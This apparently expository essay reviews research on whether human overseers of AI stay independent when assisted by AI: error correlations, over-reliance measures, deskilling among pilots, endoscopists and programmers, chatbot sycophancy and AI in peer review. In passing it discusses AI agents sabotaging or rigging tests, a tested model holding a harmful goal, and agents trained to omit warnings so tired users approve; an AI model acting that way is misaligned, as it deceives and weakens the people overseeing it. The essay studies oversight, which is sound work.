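A model from another company has advantages that error correlations don't measure. The company under evaluation can't alter or withdraw it. If the tested model learned a harmful goal in training, another company's model is also less likely to share that goal than a copy or a closely related model is, although none of these studies tested that.

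To provide an independent check, a second model has to search the transcripts itself. If it reviews only the ones the first model picked, both will miss any dangerous transcript the first left out, however different their errors are.

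## How to measure whether an assisted judgment is still independent

Institutions can test people on cases with known answers, just as they can test AI monitors. To find out whether evaluators who read an AI tool's summaries still catch its mistakes, an institute has to compare them with people who judged the same cases without the tool, and look separately at the cases the tool got wrong. Many studies of AI advice instead report measures that are easier to obtain.

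### Why simpler measures mislead

The easiest method is to ask the evaluators. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice, 20 of which included subjective measures such as people's confidence or their trust in the system. But people may report high trust in a system just because it agrees with them. They can also be wrong about how much a tool helps. Some software developers told METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that AI had made them much faster, but METR had found in an earlier study that such estimates can be quite unreliable.

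Sixteen of the 22 experiments measured the accuracy of people's final decisions. This shows whether the advice helped overall, but not whether people could tell good advice from bad. If people who are right 70% of the time start copying an AI that is right 80% of the time, their accuracy rises by ten points and they catch none of its mistakes. (Accuracy also depends on whether people double-count evidence that they and the AI share, which *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) and *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) model mathematically.)

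An evaluator can agree with the AI and still be judging independently, because both may be right. If she agrees with it more often once she sees its answers, she may be accepting its corrections or its mistakes, and the agreement rate alone can't show which.

### An example with 200 cases

Suppose an AI tool is wrong on 40 of 200 yes-or-no cases. One group of people judges all 200 without the tool, and an equally able group judges them with it. The numbers are invented:

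| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 160 cases the tool gets right | 116 | 152 |
| Right on the 40 cases the tool gets wrong | 24 | 12 |
| Right on all 200 cases | 140 (70%) | 164 (82%) |
| Share of the tool's errors that people catch | 60% | 30% |
| Cases that people and tool both get wrong | 16 | 28 |
| Correlation between their errors | 0.11 | 0.68 |

With the tool, people get 36 cases right that they would have gotten wrong without it, and 12 wrong that they would have gotten right. They do slightly better than the tool alone, which gets 160 right. An institution that only wanted accurate decisions should let them use it.

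The result looks worse if the institution wants people to check the tool and investigates only when they disagree with it. The institution would miss 28 errors instead of 16, because it wouldn't investigate cases where the person and the tool give the same wrong answer. But it would have only 20 disagreements to investigate instead of 68.

The error correlation compares the cases where people and tool are right or wrong together with those where only one of them is wrong:

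φ = (both wrong × both right − only tool wrong × only person wrong) / √(tool wrong × tool right × person wrong × person right)

Without the tool, this is (16 × 116 − 24 × 44) / √(40 × 160 × 60 × 140), or about 0.11. With the tool, it is (28 × 152 − 12 × 8) / √(40 × 160 × 36 × 164), or about 0.68. The first figure is above zero because people also found the cases that were difficult for the tool somewhat harder.

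A higher correlation doesn't always mean that people have become a worse check. Ideal users might accept all the tool's correct answers and still catch 24 of its 40 errors. They would be right on 184 cases and would miss no error they would have caught alone. Yet the correlation would be 0.59, because the tool would also have made all their remaining mistakes. Comparing the share of AI errors people catch with and without assistance is therefore a more direct test of whether the tool has done harm.

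That share is hard to measure precisely when the AI makes few errors. Even with 40 errors, the fall from 60% to 30% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. A tool that was right 98% of the time would make four errors in 200 cases, so researchers would need about 2,000 cases to find 40.

### Asking people twice

If researchers compare separate groups with and without AI assistance, they can find that assisted people catch fewer errors, but they can't tell who changed their minds. To learn that, they usually ask each person for an answer, show them the AI's advice, and ask again. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. It leaves out initial agreements, which don't clearly show whether the person relied on the AI.

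Suppose the figures in the table came from one group that answered before and after seeing the advice, and that nobody abandoned an answer the tool agreed with. The group first disagreed with the tool on 68 cases. The tool was right in 44 of them and wrong in 24. The group switched to the tool's answer in 36 of the 44 and 12 of the 24, so their switch fraction is 48 out of 68, or 71%. But another group could reach 71% by switching in all 44 cases where the tool was right and only four where it was wrong.

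Researchers can distinguish these groups with two further rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice, and relative self-reliance is how often people who start out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. The first group has a relative AI reliance of 82% and a relative self-reliance of 50%, compared with 100% and 83% for the second.

In the strict sense, the first group over-relied 12 times, each time giving up a correct answer for wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis found that about half the experiments in their review used a looser definition, which counts every acceptance of wrong advice. By that definition, the group over-relied 28 times, including 16 cases it would have got wrong anyway.

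If the answer is a number, such as a probability of harm, researchers can use the "weight of advice", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes. If someone first estimates 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, she has moved three-quarters of the way to the AI's estimate, so the weight is 0.75. Like the switch fraction, this measures how much the advice influenced her but not whether she was right to move.

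*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) tabulates results from seven medical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In the largest set of judgments, 21 endoscopists examined 504 video clips of bowel lesions. The AI's advice raised their accuracy from 77% to 80%, although the AI alone was only 73% accurate. But on the clips the AI got wrong, their accuracy fell from 52% to 42%. The correlation between their errors and the AI's rose from 0.36 to 0.59. This is a milder version of the pattern in the invented example.

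The share of AI errors caught fell in six of the seven studies, by between 4 and 10 percentage points. In the exception, a small study of spinal X-rays, orthopaedists caught 50 of the AI's 64 errors before seeing its answers and 55 afterwards. Perhaps a surprising answer made some of them look again.

Asking evaluators for a first answer might make them do better in an experiment than they do at work, if they normally start with the AI's summary. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people rely less on bad advice if they have to decide before they see it. Comparing separate groups avoids this problem.

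### Three experiments

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared ways of helping people check facts. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, each with a verdict from trained raters. They also built an AI fact-checker, based on a Gemini model, that searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences. On the 280 it was least confident about, it was right on only 60.5%, while majority votes of unassisted people were right on 71.3%.

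The researchers then divided people from the same pool of participants into ten groups, one unassisted and nine that saw different versions of the AI's help. On those 280 sentences, people who saw the evidence, the reasoning and the verdict were 86% accurate when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% for the unassisted group. When the AI was wrong, their odds of giving the correct rating were roughly half those of the unassisted group. Also showing the AI's confidence, which was low for all these sentences, did not prevent this over-reliance. A bonus for accuracy worth an hour's pay did not prevent it either, so lack of effort is probably not the whole explanation.

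People who saw only the search results and selected quotations were right 79.3% of the time when the AI's hidden verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for the unassisted group, but that difference could easily be chance. So this kind of assistance helped without measurable harm. People who saw the verdict without reasons or a confidence level fell in between. They did somewhat worse on the AI's mistakes, but the difference was not statistically significant.

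Jain and colleagues acknowledge a limit to the good result for evidence. They sorted the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right, but an AI can find good evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would do if the quotations were badly chosen.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used a wider range of questions, including ones on general knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. In one condition, people saw the two answers the model GPT-5-mini ranked as most likely, each with a short explanation. The researchers tested this help on 122 questions where the model had low confidence. It got 46 of them right and 76 wrong.

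When the model was right, its suggestions raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. When it was wrong, accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, which was not a statistically significant change. People adopted one of the model's suggestions 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they were only slightly able to tell good advice from bad.

People did no worse than the comparison group on the model's mistakes, so this isn't over-reliance in the strict sense, though Xu and colleagues call it that. They also did not clearly do better on those mistakes. The correlation between their errors and the model's still rose, from 0.26 to 0.36 by the published figures, much as it did for the ideal users who lost nothing.

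This comparison may also have hidden some harm. The supposedly unassisted participants could use the internet and other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely only on AI, so some may already have picked up mistakes like GPT-5-mini's before the researchers measured their baseline. In the study by Shi and colleagues, where a model also offered several candidate answers, participants' accuracy when the model was wrong was 16 points lower with its help than without it.

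The most favourable evidence comes from law. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County on debt cases in which the defendant hasn't responded. The court must check that the creditor's papers meet the legal requirements before it grants judgment, and its attorneys have about four minutes per case. The AI assistant indicated whether each of seven requirements was satisfied and gave reasons, with quotations linked to their source pages.

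The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, randomly gave some of them the assistant, and had each student review 12 cases. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster. They were also more accurate than the assistant on six of the seven requirements. They caught most of its mistakes, but unassisted students generally got slightly more of those items right.

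The students relied on the AI somewhat too much, but they gained far more from its correct advice than they lost to its bad advice. They overruled it most of the times they should have, even though it gave both a verdict and reasons, the combination that did the most harm in the fact-checking study. This result is evidence against the view that people who think with AI can no longer check it.

Several differences might explain this. Jain and colleagues looked only at sentences the AI was unsure about, while the students reviewed ordinary cases. The students also had legal training and could settle most questions by reading a date or a sum on the cited page. An evaluator deciding whether an AI agent's odd behaviour was sabotage has no such page to check. The students also had 10 minutes per case, more than twice as long as the court's attorneys.

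The study also provides little evidence about rare, serious errors, because only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved a defect that should have stopped the judgment. The assisted students detected 9 of these (82%) and the unassisted students 8 (73%).

### What these experiments miss

In all three experiments, the researchers chose the questions. An overseer often has to choose them herself, and AI help may change which ones she asks. Xu and colleagues found an example when they tested a second kind of help, in which the AI split a task into smaller parts. When the task was to judge whether an AI was behaving deceptively in a conversation about gardening, the assisting AI produced subtasks about gardening. People could have answered all of these correctly without considering deception. This kind of help brought no improvement on any of the three sets of deception questions.

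The questions in the court study were even more fixed, because both groups used a checklist. Its measures couldn't have shown whether the assistant made reviewers less likely to think of a legal problem missing from the list. To study this, researchers would have to let people decide what to investigate, then compare the concerns that assisted and unassisted people raise.

Reliance may also change over months, and most studies are too short to show it. Raees and Papangelis say that how reliance develops over time is under-explored, and that 20 of their 22 experiments used novices. Jain and colleagues ran a later round with people who had practised fact-checking. Without help, they were right on 74.1% of the hard sentences, compared with 67.3% for the earlier unassisted group. The evidence that had helped before no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the AI's full output with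 its confidence reduced their accuracy to 70.0%. A tool can therefore pass a test when an institution adopts it and be harmful later, even if the tool hasn't changed. Worledge and colleagues plan to follow court staff for a year.

A long study needs people who are still willing and able to work without AI. METR struggled to find them for an experiment on programming speed that began in August 2025. It randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, but a growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had left some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off, but it thinks the main cause was that developers had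 come to expect more from AI. It concluded that the experiment did not reliably measure how much AI speeds people up.

A study of overseers could go wrong in the same way. If only evaluators who are comfortable working alone volunteer, the baseline will overstate what their colleagues could do unaided. But if years of AI use have weakened everyone's unaided judgment, the baseline will fall and the tool will look less harmful than it was. In the 200-case example, people who once caught 24 of the tool's 40 errors might now catch only 14 without it. Using the tool would then appear to make them miss two more errors instead of 12.

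All these measures also require the right answers, which evaluators of a new model often don't have because they are still trying to find out whether the model is safe. They can plant known errors or ask experts, but the experts may consult the same AI. If the experts accept an error from it, that error enters the answer key, and evaluators will then mark people who repeat it as right and people who catch it as wrong. Jain and colleagues expect reliable expert answers to become harder to get as AI improves.

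### When the AI follows its user

Participants in these three experiments saw AI advice prepared in advance, so their own views could not affect it. In a conversation, the user can also influence the AI. If an evaluator mistakenly thinks a transcript is harmless, tells a chatbot so and asks whether it agrees, the chatbot may repeat her mistake in what appears to be a second opinion.

*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) studied this with 60 people who had little experience of chatbots. The participants ranked items by their usefulness in imaginary survival situations, discussed the problem with GPT-4o and then submitted a final ranking. The researchers compared the participants' rankings with expert rankings that GPT-4o had not seen.

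People whose first rankings were worse also received worse advice. GPT-4o recommended about one more wrong item for every four additional wrong items in a user's first ranking. Users' final rankings also tended to be less accurate when GPT-4o repeated more of their mistakes.

A hard situation might mislead the user and GPT-4o separately, producing some of this pattern without either influencing the other. But the effects of training suggest that influence also contributed. After some participants learned to keep their assumptions out of their questions and to ask for criticism, GPT-4o became much less likely to put wrong items in the same positions as they had. The training didn't reduce the overall share of their errors that GPT-4o repeated, though.

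If the AI's answer depends on what the user says, so do the cases it gets wrong. An AI that would have been right alone may give a wrong answer because the evaluator suggested it, and a study that records only the final advice will count this as an AI error that she failed to catch. To distinguish errors the evaluator prompted from errors the AI would have made anyway, researchers need a baseline for the AI too. They can get one by asking it the same question in a fresh conversation without the evaluator's view. An evaluator can take a similar precaution by writing down her own conclusion and not mentioning it until the AI has answered.

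## Loss of skill among the people who check AI

Writing down her own conclusion first helps an evaluator only if she can still reach a good one without the AI. People who doubt this often call the problem deskilling, which strictly means losing the ability to do a task unaided after a machine has taken it over. In that sense, an evaluator who read transcripts well three years ago may have been deskilled. But a colleague who has always started from AI summaries may never have learned to read transcripts, and another may read them as well as ever but skim because she knows the tool is running.

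Switching the tool off helps tell these cases apart. Someone who was only skimming should recover almost at once, someone out of practice will need a while, and someone who never learned will need teaching. But most experiments switch the tool off only briefly, so their results often fit more than one explanation.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described how automating an industrial plant can leave its operators least able to help when they are needed most. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they couldn't think how to automate. In a largely automatic plant, those tasks are watching the system and taking over when it fails.

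Operators learn to control a plant by controlling it. Once an automatic system takes over and they only watch, they lose their fine timing and have more trouble recalling knowledge they rarely use. They also know less about what the plant is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this. When the automatic system fails, something unusual has probably gone wrong, so operators whose skills have weakened need more skill than average to handle it.

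Bainbridge thought watching a machine was in some ways worse than taking over from it. Even highly motivated people can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator who has to check those decisions has "an impossible task".

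The first people to monitor automated plants had run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills. An automated plant could therefore seem safe for years while nobody replaced the skills that kept it safe. Her final irony was that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

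The argument depends on routine cases being good practice for hard ones. This is probably true of running a chemical plant, but it's less obvious for reading transcripts. If an AI tool picks out the twelve strangest transcripts from four hundred, the evaluator gets more practice with strange cases than she would by reading at random. But she also sees less ordinary behaviour, so she may become worse at recognising what is strange.

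### What pilots forgot

Airlines' decades of experience with automation help test Bainbridge's claim. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, but only two said they at least sometimes practised with all the main automatic aids off. Even so, their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact.

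The pilots had more trouble with the thinking involved in flying, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. When they navigated without the flight computer, they missed five of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of almost 4,700 feet. A 1971 experiment found a similar difference in pilots who had stopped flying for four months.

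The pilots also reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time on full autopilot, compared with 7% when they flew by hand without guidance. Their performance on the thinking tasks was related to how much their minds wandered while the automation was on. Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots may keep these skills if they stay actively engaged in supervising the automation. This is encouraging for AI overseers, whose work is almost entirely thinking. But the study tested each pilot only once, so it can't show how much skill any of them had lost, or whether mind-wandering caused the loss.

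Other evidence on hand-flying was less reassuring. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) cites a 2010 study in which pilots averaged between 2.4 and 3.2 on manoeuvres where they needed a 4 to meet official standards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, estimated that pilots used automation for 90% of flight time. In 2013 it encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, but three years later it didn't know whether they had. Some of its inspectors also said they didn't know how to assess a pilot's monitoring beyond listening for the crew's spoken announcements.

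### The colonoscopy studies

The best-known evidence that AI causes deskilling comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on. The study compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with unassisted ones from the three months after. It left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI's arrival, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

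Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795). Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per colonoscopy as before.

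Other changes over the same months may have contributed to the fall in detection rates. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the change could have affected their result. They also found the largest falls at the centres with the highest initial detection rates, which could be regression to the mean (unusually high figures tend to be followed by more ordinary ones). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation. The computer scientist Venet Osmani, quoted in Science Media Centre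 Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

The colonoscopies done with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, a lower rate than without AI a few months earlier, though the difference was not statistically significant. The doctors may have lost some skill and the AI only partly made up for it, but the figures would look the same if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

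In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest calling the change "skill reallocation". Doctors who trust the AI to spot growths might put more effort into exposing the whole surface of the bowel and deciding what to do about what they find. That would be harmless as long as they could still manage when the AI was off or wrong. In their reply to this and other letters, the Polish researchers described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials.

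Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months seems a short time for someone with 28 years' experience to lose the ability to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to AI may become less motivated and less focused without it. This would still harm patients, but it should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

A Norwegian trial supports this reading, though only weakly. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

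| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish estimate, a 31% reduction in the odds of finding an adenoma, lies outside that range. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the harm may be real but temporary.

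The trial also has weaknesses. AI didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The inexperienced doctors had up to two years to improve during the trial, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes as reassuring a separate three-year study in which doctors' unassisted detection didn't decline after they started using AI. Pedersen and colleagues note that ordinary learning could again explain this.

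None of these studies randomly assigned some doctors to months of AI use and others to none, then tested both groups without it. Until somebody does this, it will be hard to say whether AI makes experienced doctors worse.

### Learning with AI help

There is stronger evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library they had never used. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored about four points lower on average and weren't significantly faster at the tasks.

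The difference was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which was probably good practice. Shen and Tamkin point out that people need this skill to catch mistakes in code that AI writes.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write everything averaged 39%, and four who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. Two others, who had it write the code but then asked questions until they understood it, averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and because the programmers chose their own methods, the better learners may have been more curious to begin with.

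*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports an even quicker effect. In one experiment, people worked on eleven fraction problems with or without GPT-5 and then three more without it. Those who had used GPT-5 solved 71% of the last three, compared with 77% for the others. The gap was larger in an earlier experiment, at 57% compared with 74%, but that experiment's method of excluding weak participants may have exaggerated the difference.

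Lack of practice may explain why the AI group did worse, since fifteen minutes with a chatbot can't have erased what they learned at school. The group without AI had just practised on eleven problems, while most of the AI group said they had mainly asked for the answers. Some people may also have stopped trying. In the earlier experiment, people who had used AI skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% for the others. In the later one, the figures were 10% and 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants' pay didn't depend on getting the answers right, so an evaluator with more at stake might persist for longer. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) similarly found that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone.

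These experiments lasted minutes or hours, so they can't show what happens over a career. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and compared their online records with entry to contests that ban AI. The results were consistent with these contests admitting people who use AI alongside practice and excluding those who use it instead of practice. Two programmers can produce equally good work with AI even if only one could have done it alone, so an institute that hires evaluators based on AI-assisted work might not notice whether they could do the work without AI.

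*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) identifies the same blind spot across a whole economy. Companies can record in detail how people use AI at work, but these records mostly show people using skills they already have, and much less about whether newcomers are acquiring those skills. The paper doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale, only that current data would show it poorly. Such data would also have shown no problem at Bainbridge's plants, which depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand.

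### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to people who supervise AI agents. Developers can't test everything an agent might do, so they rely on users to watch it and approve its actions. But agents produce more than users can read, and they ask for approval so often that users stop paying attention. With long use, the paper argues, users also think less critically and lose the skills they would need to intervene.

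Problems of attention are well documented. For example, Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These developers may have had all the skill they needed but not used it.

The claim that the damage lasts is more of an inference. Much of the evidence concerns people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who checked an AI's work. The paper describes no study that tested overseers' unaided skills before and after months of supervising agents. Careful checking might even help overseers practice their skills, as the pilots who stayed engaged suggest. It seems safer to say that people lose skills when they stop doing the thinking themselves, and that some forms of oversight encourage this.

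Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential feedback loop. Developers may use people's approvals to train later systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward agents for writing summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next users even less careful.

Careless approval produces this loop only if users approve a plan more often when it leaves out a warning, perhaps because a warning makes them stop and think. Suppose an agent can either warn that its plan might delete some customer records or leave the warning out. An alert user might approve the plan 70% of the time with the warning and 30% of the time without it, because she asks what will happen to the records. Training on her approvals would favour honesty. Training on the approvals of a user who approved both versions 95% of the time would favour neither.

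Some users probably behave like this. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer and trust models that agree with them too readily, but they don't report a case of tired overseers making a later model harder to oversee. They also note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems. This weakens human feedback as a way of correcting models, but it should also limit the damage tired users can do.

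The loop would affect professional evaluators less directly, since developers don't normally train models on their approvals. However, if a developer fixes only the faults that evaluators report, later models will tend to have the kinds of fault that evaluators are bad at finding.

### Which skills an AI evaluator needs

No published study seems to have measured whether professional AI evaluators are losing their skills, so the evidence has to come from doctors, pilots and programmers. Programmers are probably the closest comparison. Shen and Tamkin argue that people who oversee AI-written code need to find errors, read code and understand the principles behind it, but have less need to remember exact syntax. An evaluator needs the same abilities to tell whether an agent repaired a test or rigged it.

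She also has to notice behaviour in a transcript that nobody told her to look for, and think of dangers that the existing tests don't cover. To evaluate a model's knowledge of biology, she has to know enough biology to tell a dangerous answer from plausible nonsense.

Many current evaluators presumably learned to program, or studied biology, before chatbots could do much of the work for them. In that respect they resemble the first generation of Bainbridge's operators. But AI agents have been doing long tasks for only a few years, so nobody has 28 years' experience of reading their transcripts. Models, unlike adenomas, also change quickly, and knowing how one model hides its mistakes may be little help with the next. Evaluators are therefore often learning something new with an AI assistant at hand, like Shen and Tamkin's programmers. For them, never acquiring the skills each new model requires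 is probably a bigger risk than forgetting old ones.

Evaluators also have fewer chances to learn from their mistakes. Bainbridge thought operators' knowledge develops only through use and feedback. A programmer gets an error message and a doctor gets a laboratory report, but an evaluator who overlooks subtle sabotage may never find out. Reading transcripts without AI might not teach her much unless somebody can tell her what she missed.

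Evaluators could perhaps do without some of these skills if they became good at directing AI instead. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI in medicine to calculators and autopilot, and few people mind that calculators have made accountants slower at long division. An evaluator who asks precise questions, compares several tools and tests them on planted examples may well find more problems than a colleague who is only good at reading transcripts.

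But directing AI well depends partly on the older skills. The evaluator has to know what sabotage looks like to plant a realistic example without an AI's help. She also needs some idea of what the transcript could have contained to suspect that a summary has left something out. The accountant can forget long division because other people have established that calculators do it correctly. Nobody has yet established that AI tools detect sabotage correctly, and the people who try will need to recognise sabotage themselves.

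## AI assistance in scientific peer review

There is little research on how AI affects the judgment of professional AI evaluators, but much more on another group of overseers, the scientists who review each other's papers. Peer review is a good place to look for lost independence because a journal or conference asks several experts to judge the same paper separately and records their verdicts before combining them into a decision. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, even publishes the reviews of papers it rejects.

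Reviewers disagreed a good deal before chatbots existed. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) describe a 2014 experiment in which two committees for the NeurIPS conference judged the same papers independently and reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. This suggests that the committees weren't making all the same mistakes. If AI help made reviewers agree more, it might be because they were judging papers more accurately or because they were adopting the chatbot's judgments.

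### The ICML 2026 experiment

In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 24,661 papers and had two policies on reviewers' use of AI. One banned language models at every stage. The other let reviewers use them to understand the paper and related research and to polish their own writing, but not to look for strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions or draft the review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) found that 32 of 63 leading AI conferences allowed limited use of this kind and 13 banned AI completely.

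Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, worked with the organisers to compare the two policies. Authors could insist on the ban, and those of about 29% of main-track papers did. Of the other 16,877 papers, the experiment randomly moved 1,686 to the ban and left the rest under the permissive policy:

| | Ban | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
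| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average confidence of reviewers (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average length of a review | 3,383 characters | 3,633 characters |

About half of the reviewers had said they would accept either policy. The researchers also randomly assigned 1,920 of these reviewers, all with papers that allowed AI help, to one policy or the other. Of the papers they reviewed, 940 received at least one review from each group, and the two groups' scores on the same paper differed by an average of only 0.002 points.

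Only the length of the reviews clearly changed. Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee a paper's reviews and recommend a decision, rated the reviews of papers under the permissive policy slightly higher. But about half of this advantage disappeared when Kim, Deng and colleagues adjusted for length, and they found no advantage when they compared reviews of the same paper.

### What the averages leave open

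These results are good evidence that a conference that replaced a ban with limited permission could expect much the same scores and decisions. They are weaker evidence about the effects of AI, because many reviewers ignored the rules. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted at least one forbidden use, most often brainstorming feedback or questions. Common reasons were workload and uncertainty about what the rules allowed. The real rates may be higher, since fewer than one in ten of those eligible answered and the survey excluded people the conference had already caught.

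Rule-breaking on this scale makes the two groups more alike, so any effect of AI on scores will look smaller than it is. Pangram's AI detector classed 48% of reviews as human-written among reviewers randomly assigned to the ban and 35% among those assigned to the permissive policy. By that measure, the assigned policy changed how only about 13 in every 100 reviews were written. The margin of error on the comparison within papers is about 0.07 points either way, so AI could have raised the scores in those reviews by about half a point each (0.07 ÷ 0.13) without the experiment detecting it. The comparison between papers is more precise, but by the same reasoning it could have missed an effect of about a quarter of a point.

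Even if every reviewer had followed the rules, comparing the two policies would not have settled whether reviewers stayed independent, because averages can stay the same while reviewers' errors become more alike. A conference can also accept 27% of papers under each policy but accept different papers.

Kim, Deng and colleagues don't report how closely reviewers of the same paper agreed under each policy, which would be the obvious check for shared error. The nearest figure they give is the standard deviation of papers' average scores, which was 0.74 under the ban and 0.72 under the permissive policy. Shared errors don't cancel out in an average, so more of them should widen this spread, and there is no sign of that here. But AI might also make reviewers avoid very high and very low scores, which would narrow the spread and could hide an increase in shared error.

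Researchers could run a better test with the conference's data. Going by Pangram's figures, and assuming that reviewers chose independently whether to use AI, any two reviews of a paper would both show signs of AI use about 17% of the time for papers moved to the policy banning AI and 40% of the time for papers under the permissive policy. If AI makes reviewers' scores much more alike, agreement should be higher under the permissive policy. Greater agreement could still mean that AI had helped reviewers notice the same real flaws, so researchers would also need some papers with known flaws.

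NeurIPS began an experiment in 2026 that should show the effects of AI help more directly. It randomly assigns volunteers to review alone, with open-ended AI help or with structured AI help.

### Two studies at ICLR

An earlier experiment at ICLR 2025 tested a much narrower kind of help. Thakkar and colleagues built a system from several instances of the model Claude Sonnet 3.5. It read each paper along with a finished review, and commented on vague criticisms, unprofessional remarks and questions that the paper already answered. It was not supposed to suggest new criticisms, and it didn't see the reviewer's scores. For example, one reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed to a table of results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3.

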